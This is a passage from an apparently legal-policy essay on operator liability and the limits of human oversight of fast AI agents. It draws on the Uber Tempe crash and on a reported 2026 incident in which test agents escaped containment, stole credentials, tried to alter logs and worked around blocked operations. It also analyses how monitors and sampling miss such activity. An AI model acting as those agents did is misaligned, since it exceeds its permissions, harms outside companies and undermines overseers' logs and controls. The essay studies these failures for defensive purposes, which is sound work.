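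An operator might also argue that the reports concerned a different model. That argument was stronger in July than in September, because by then OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had described similar conduct by several models from two makers.

Companies may worry that publishing an incident will help people sue them. American federal courts reduce that risk by generally not letting a claimant use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent before. This rule does not protect the facts of the incident. Toner points out that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell even the government about the break-in. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can protect itself by staying silent, and the next operator can then truthfully say that it had never heard of such an incident.

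## Can people supervise and contain a fast agent?

An operator that can foresee a break-in still needs a workable way to prevent it. Many of the precautions proposed so far involve someone watching the agent, and requiring this makes sense only if people can do it. If they can't, the duty doesn't protect outsiders and mainly determines who gets blamed.

### Trusting a machine and watching one

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published an experiment on whether people keep trusting a robot after it makes a mistake. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it first entered the wrong room and circled there. Minutes later the researchers released artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit the participants had not used, although a lit sign marked the door they had come in by. All 26 participants followed the robot,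 including those it had first led into the wrong room.

In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Two of the six participants went that way, two waited beside the robot, and two left by the door they knew.

The participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger, and in the main trial the exit the robot indicated wasn't obviously wrong. But the result counts against the common assumption that people become sceptical of a machine once they have seen it fail. An operator should not rely on staff to distrust an agent just because they know about an earlier incident.

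Watching for a rare fault is difficult even for someone who distrusts the machine. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional step that was twice as long. They missed about one in six of these during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which killed 62 people, as an example. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and they could not recover when the autopilot disengaged.

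### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action so that it would not brake for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

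Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one a few months earlier. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

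Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

### Crumple zones and liability sponges

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. She compares the person nearest the failure, who protects the technology and the company behind it, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. Htin applies a similar term, *liability sponge*, to Vasquez and credits it to a 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

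Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, makes a related criticism of public authorities that use AI. Officials may be formally accountable for a decision they lack the time or understanding to influence, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that oversight arrangements can fail for reasons outside the overseers' control, and says the law should not make scapegoats of them.

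Vasquez fits the description only partly, because the safety board thought an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. Uber can more fairly be criticized for relying on every driver to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do. Some drivers were bound to fail, and a second person or an active emergency brake would have protected pedestrians when they did. A driver who looks at a phone and a company that has no other safeguard can both be at fault.

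An operator could set up the same arrangement by assigning one employee to watch hundreds of agent runs. If an agent then broke into a company, the victim could still sue the operator, but the operator might discipline the employee and change nothing else. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism of the EU's oversight rules, which concentrate on making overseers aware of their own bias. It argues that the focus on providers leaves out design and working context as causes of that bias.

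Htin goes further and argues that a regulator that requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach. This is a good objection to a rule that prescribes constant human attention, but a weaker one to negligence, which requires reasonable care and lets the operator choose the method. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, frames a company's duties in terms of measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". An operator that cannot watch the agent still has to consider what other measures are possible.

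### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds.

A person could just about read a short command in 22 seconds but would struggle to work out its purpose. If each action took a minute to understand, one reviewer would need 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the actions live would take three people at a time on average, and six on the Saturday.

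A large company could afford six people, but they would first have to know which actions to read. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and they opened a path into the company only in combination. Hugging Face used AI tools to sort them into about 6,280 groups of related actions. That is roughly one group a minute, which is far easier to follow, but Hugging Face did the sorting when it already knew there had been an attack.

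OpenAI's staff would have had to find these actions among everything else its agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files to their message board in a little over five days, or about nine a minute. If 20,000 of OpenAI's agents were running at once and each took one action a minute, reading everything would require 20,000 reviewers, each reading one action a minute.

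Reviewers don't need to read everything, however. If the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack were among 20,000 running at once, a reviewer who opened 100 runs at random would have had about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Earlier, when only 50 agents were using the message board, the chance of finding one of those would have been about 22 per cent. A few people sampling live runs could therefore have had a good chance of catching this attack once it spread, provided they recognised what they saw.

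Random sampling is much less useful against a lone agent. At the rate Anthropic's first search found, a random sample of 100 runs would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of including a break-in.

### Using AI to watch AI

Kolt argues that human oversight and monitoring are not enough on their own. Many people use agents because they are faster or more capable than humans, so having humans check everything defeats the purpose. Some work is also hard to judge as it happens. A manager can see that an agent running an online shop has cut its prices, but may not know for weeks whether that was sensible.

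This second difficulty matters less for protecting outsiders. A reviewer can see that an agent is hacking a company outside the test without having to judge how good its technique is.

AI monitors can keep up with the volume. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and to analyse it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's Codex has an optional *auto-review* mode, in which a second model checks any command that needs elevated permissions before the command runs. When OpenAI applied auto-review to a set of runs from the July attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. Such a check can prevent harm as well as report it, which is more than Kolt expects of monitoring. However, OpenAI tried it only on attacks it already knew about.

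Kolt warns that people may rely too much on AI monitors, and that these monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Anthropic's newer monitors, for example, accepted an agent's mistaken belief that the internet was simulated. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use an open model on its own computers instead. Operators should therefore test a monitor on realistic attack records before they need it. Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their actions, so a monitor should use logs that the agents cannot change.

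Even an accurate monitor can produce more alarms than people can handle. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. It raises about 5,100 alarms a day, of which only 95 are real. Checking them at five minutes each would take 425 hours. Staff who see more than 50 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms.

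OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At the rate of 11 July, agents could take about 320 actions in that hour. The new targets are still a large improvement. With a half-hour limit after the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the run at about 12:30, more than two hours before agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

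### The agent that looks for the gap

The comparison with industrial machinery is weaker here because an agent pursuing a goal, unlike a machine press, may search for gaps in its safeguards.

Suppose a worker's hand strays towards the blade of a press ten times a year, and the guard fails one time in a thousand. The worker would be injured about once a century. An agent that makes 17,600 different attempts on a barrier with the same failure rate is almost certain to get through. Even if the barrier failed only once in 100,000 attempts, the agent would have a 16 per cent chance of getting through. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, repeating a blocked attempt usually achieves nothing, but an agent can learn from each refusal and try something else.

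In the July attack, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so it went through the package store. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret containing 136 keys. Blocked attempts are therefore weak evidence that a barrier is adequate, and may mean the agent is still looking for a way through. An operator that sees dozens of refusals in a run has good reason to stop it.

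Engineers usually respond by adding layers of protection. If an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, its chance of getting through all three is one in a million. But if one stolen password opens all three, that chance may be as high as its chance of stealing the password. OpenAI had a version of this problem when its agents found credentials for the monitoring tool in the same store as other secrets.

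In its redesign, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single component. It puts separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider group of computers, and blocks the agents' machines from changing their own network limits. Nannini and colleagues likewise want limits on an agent's privileges to be kept outside the model. The means of stopping an agent should also be out of its reach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia sells a system that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an escaping agent.

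### What stronger containment costs

Physically disconnecting a test network removes the route that agents used in July. OpenAI would have had to copy the software packages onto the network in advance, which is inconvenient but possible. For many exercises, the result would still be a fair measure of skill, but a worse measure of how an agent attacks a live target that changes and responds to the attack.

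Tighter limits can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to contain. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. An operator that removes access should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to report that a task has become impossible.

*Least access* means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. This often causes little inconvenience for an office agent with a narrow job. It causes more for an assistant whose owner wants it to handle any task that comes up. Someone has to grant each permission the assistant lacks, and a busy employee may eventually grant everything to stop the requests.

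Automatic stops act faster than people but need a clear trigger. If every alarm in the earlier example stopped a run, agents would be interrupted by mistake about 5,000 times a day. A few events are rare and serious enough to justify stopping at once, such as contact with an address outside the permitted list or the creation of an unauthorised administrator account. Dubach would end a run whenever it crosses such a boundary, "even if the behavior looks scientifically interesting". Letting the run continue is tempting in a laboratory, where a surprising result may be the most valuable one.

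After a mistaken stop, a laboratory usually only has to repeat the test, but in ordinary business the stop itself can do harm. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll may leave half the staff unpaid, and if it restarts without a record of its progress, it may pay again the staff it had already paid. The operator has to design the task so that the agent can stop safely, for example by having it prepare all the payments before it sends any.

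### What the operator owes when nobody can keep watch

The owner of the barge *Anna C* could have put someone aboard during working hours. If no attendant could have stayed awake, the owner would have had a stronger reason to moor it better or keep it out of a crowded harbour. Similarly, an operator whose agent acts too fast for people to follow has a stronger reason to take other precautions. The operator chose the speed, so the difficulty of watching the agent does not excuse doing nothing.

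Operators often do best to slow down only the actions they cannot undo. If the file agent puts deleted documents in a holding folder for 30 days, a clerk who checks a list the next morning can still recover them, even if the agent processed 4,000 files overnight. The table applies this to the agent's main actions.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving files within one department | Yes, with a log | Automatic monitoring and occasional checks |
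| Deleting files | Only if a copy remains | A 30-day holding folder and a daily review |
| Emailing documents to a client | No | A person approves each email, with few enough to read properly |
| Connecting to an unfamiliar outside system | Often no | A network block, and an automatic stop if the agent gets past it |

In this arrangement, people still decide what the agent can reach, approve a small number of irreversible steps and respond to serious alarms, as AISI's staff did. Htin suggests ways to make human review more reliable, such as training staff on simulated failures and asking a judge to record reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. These measures suit decisions that people have time to consider.

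*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to find that making operators liable for AI errors can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor. The model is about false output, for which checking is an obvious precaution. An operator of an agent can also reduce harm by restricting its access, so liability can be useful even if it leads to no extra monitoring. The finding therefore doesn't by itself favour making developers liable for agents that nobody can monitor.

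If an operator cannot limit an agent's access, stop it in time or undo what it does, and the possible harm is serious, reasonable care may mean not running it. Blycha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about company directors and public officials. They argue that published incidents have made the danger foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They are promoting a technical system that would do this, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument does not depend on that system.

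An American court may soon have to consider what duties an AI developer has during testing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state would do better to ask why OpenAI restarted the tests in July with a route to the internet still in place, and why nothing stopped the runs automatically when agents used it, than to argue that someone should have read every action as it happened, which would be a weak argument.
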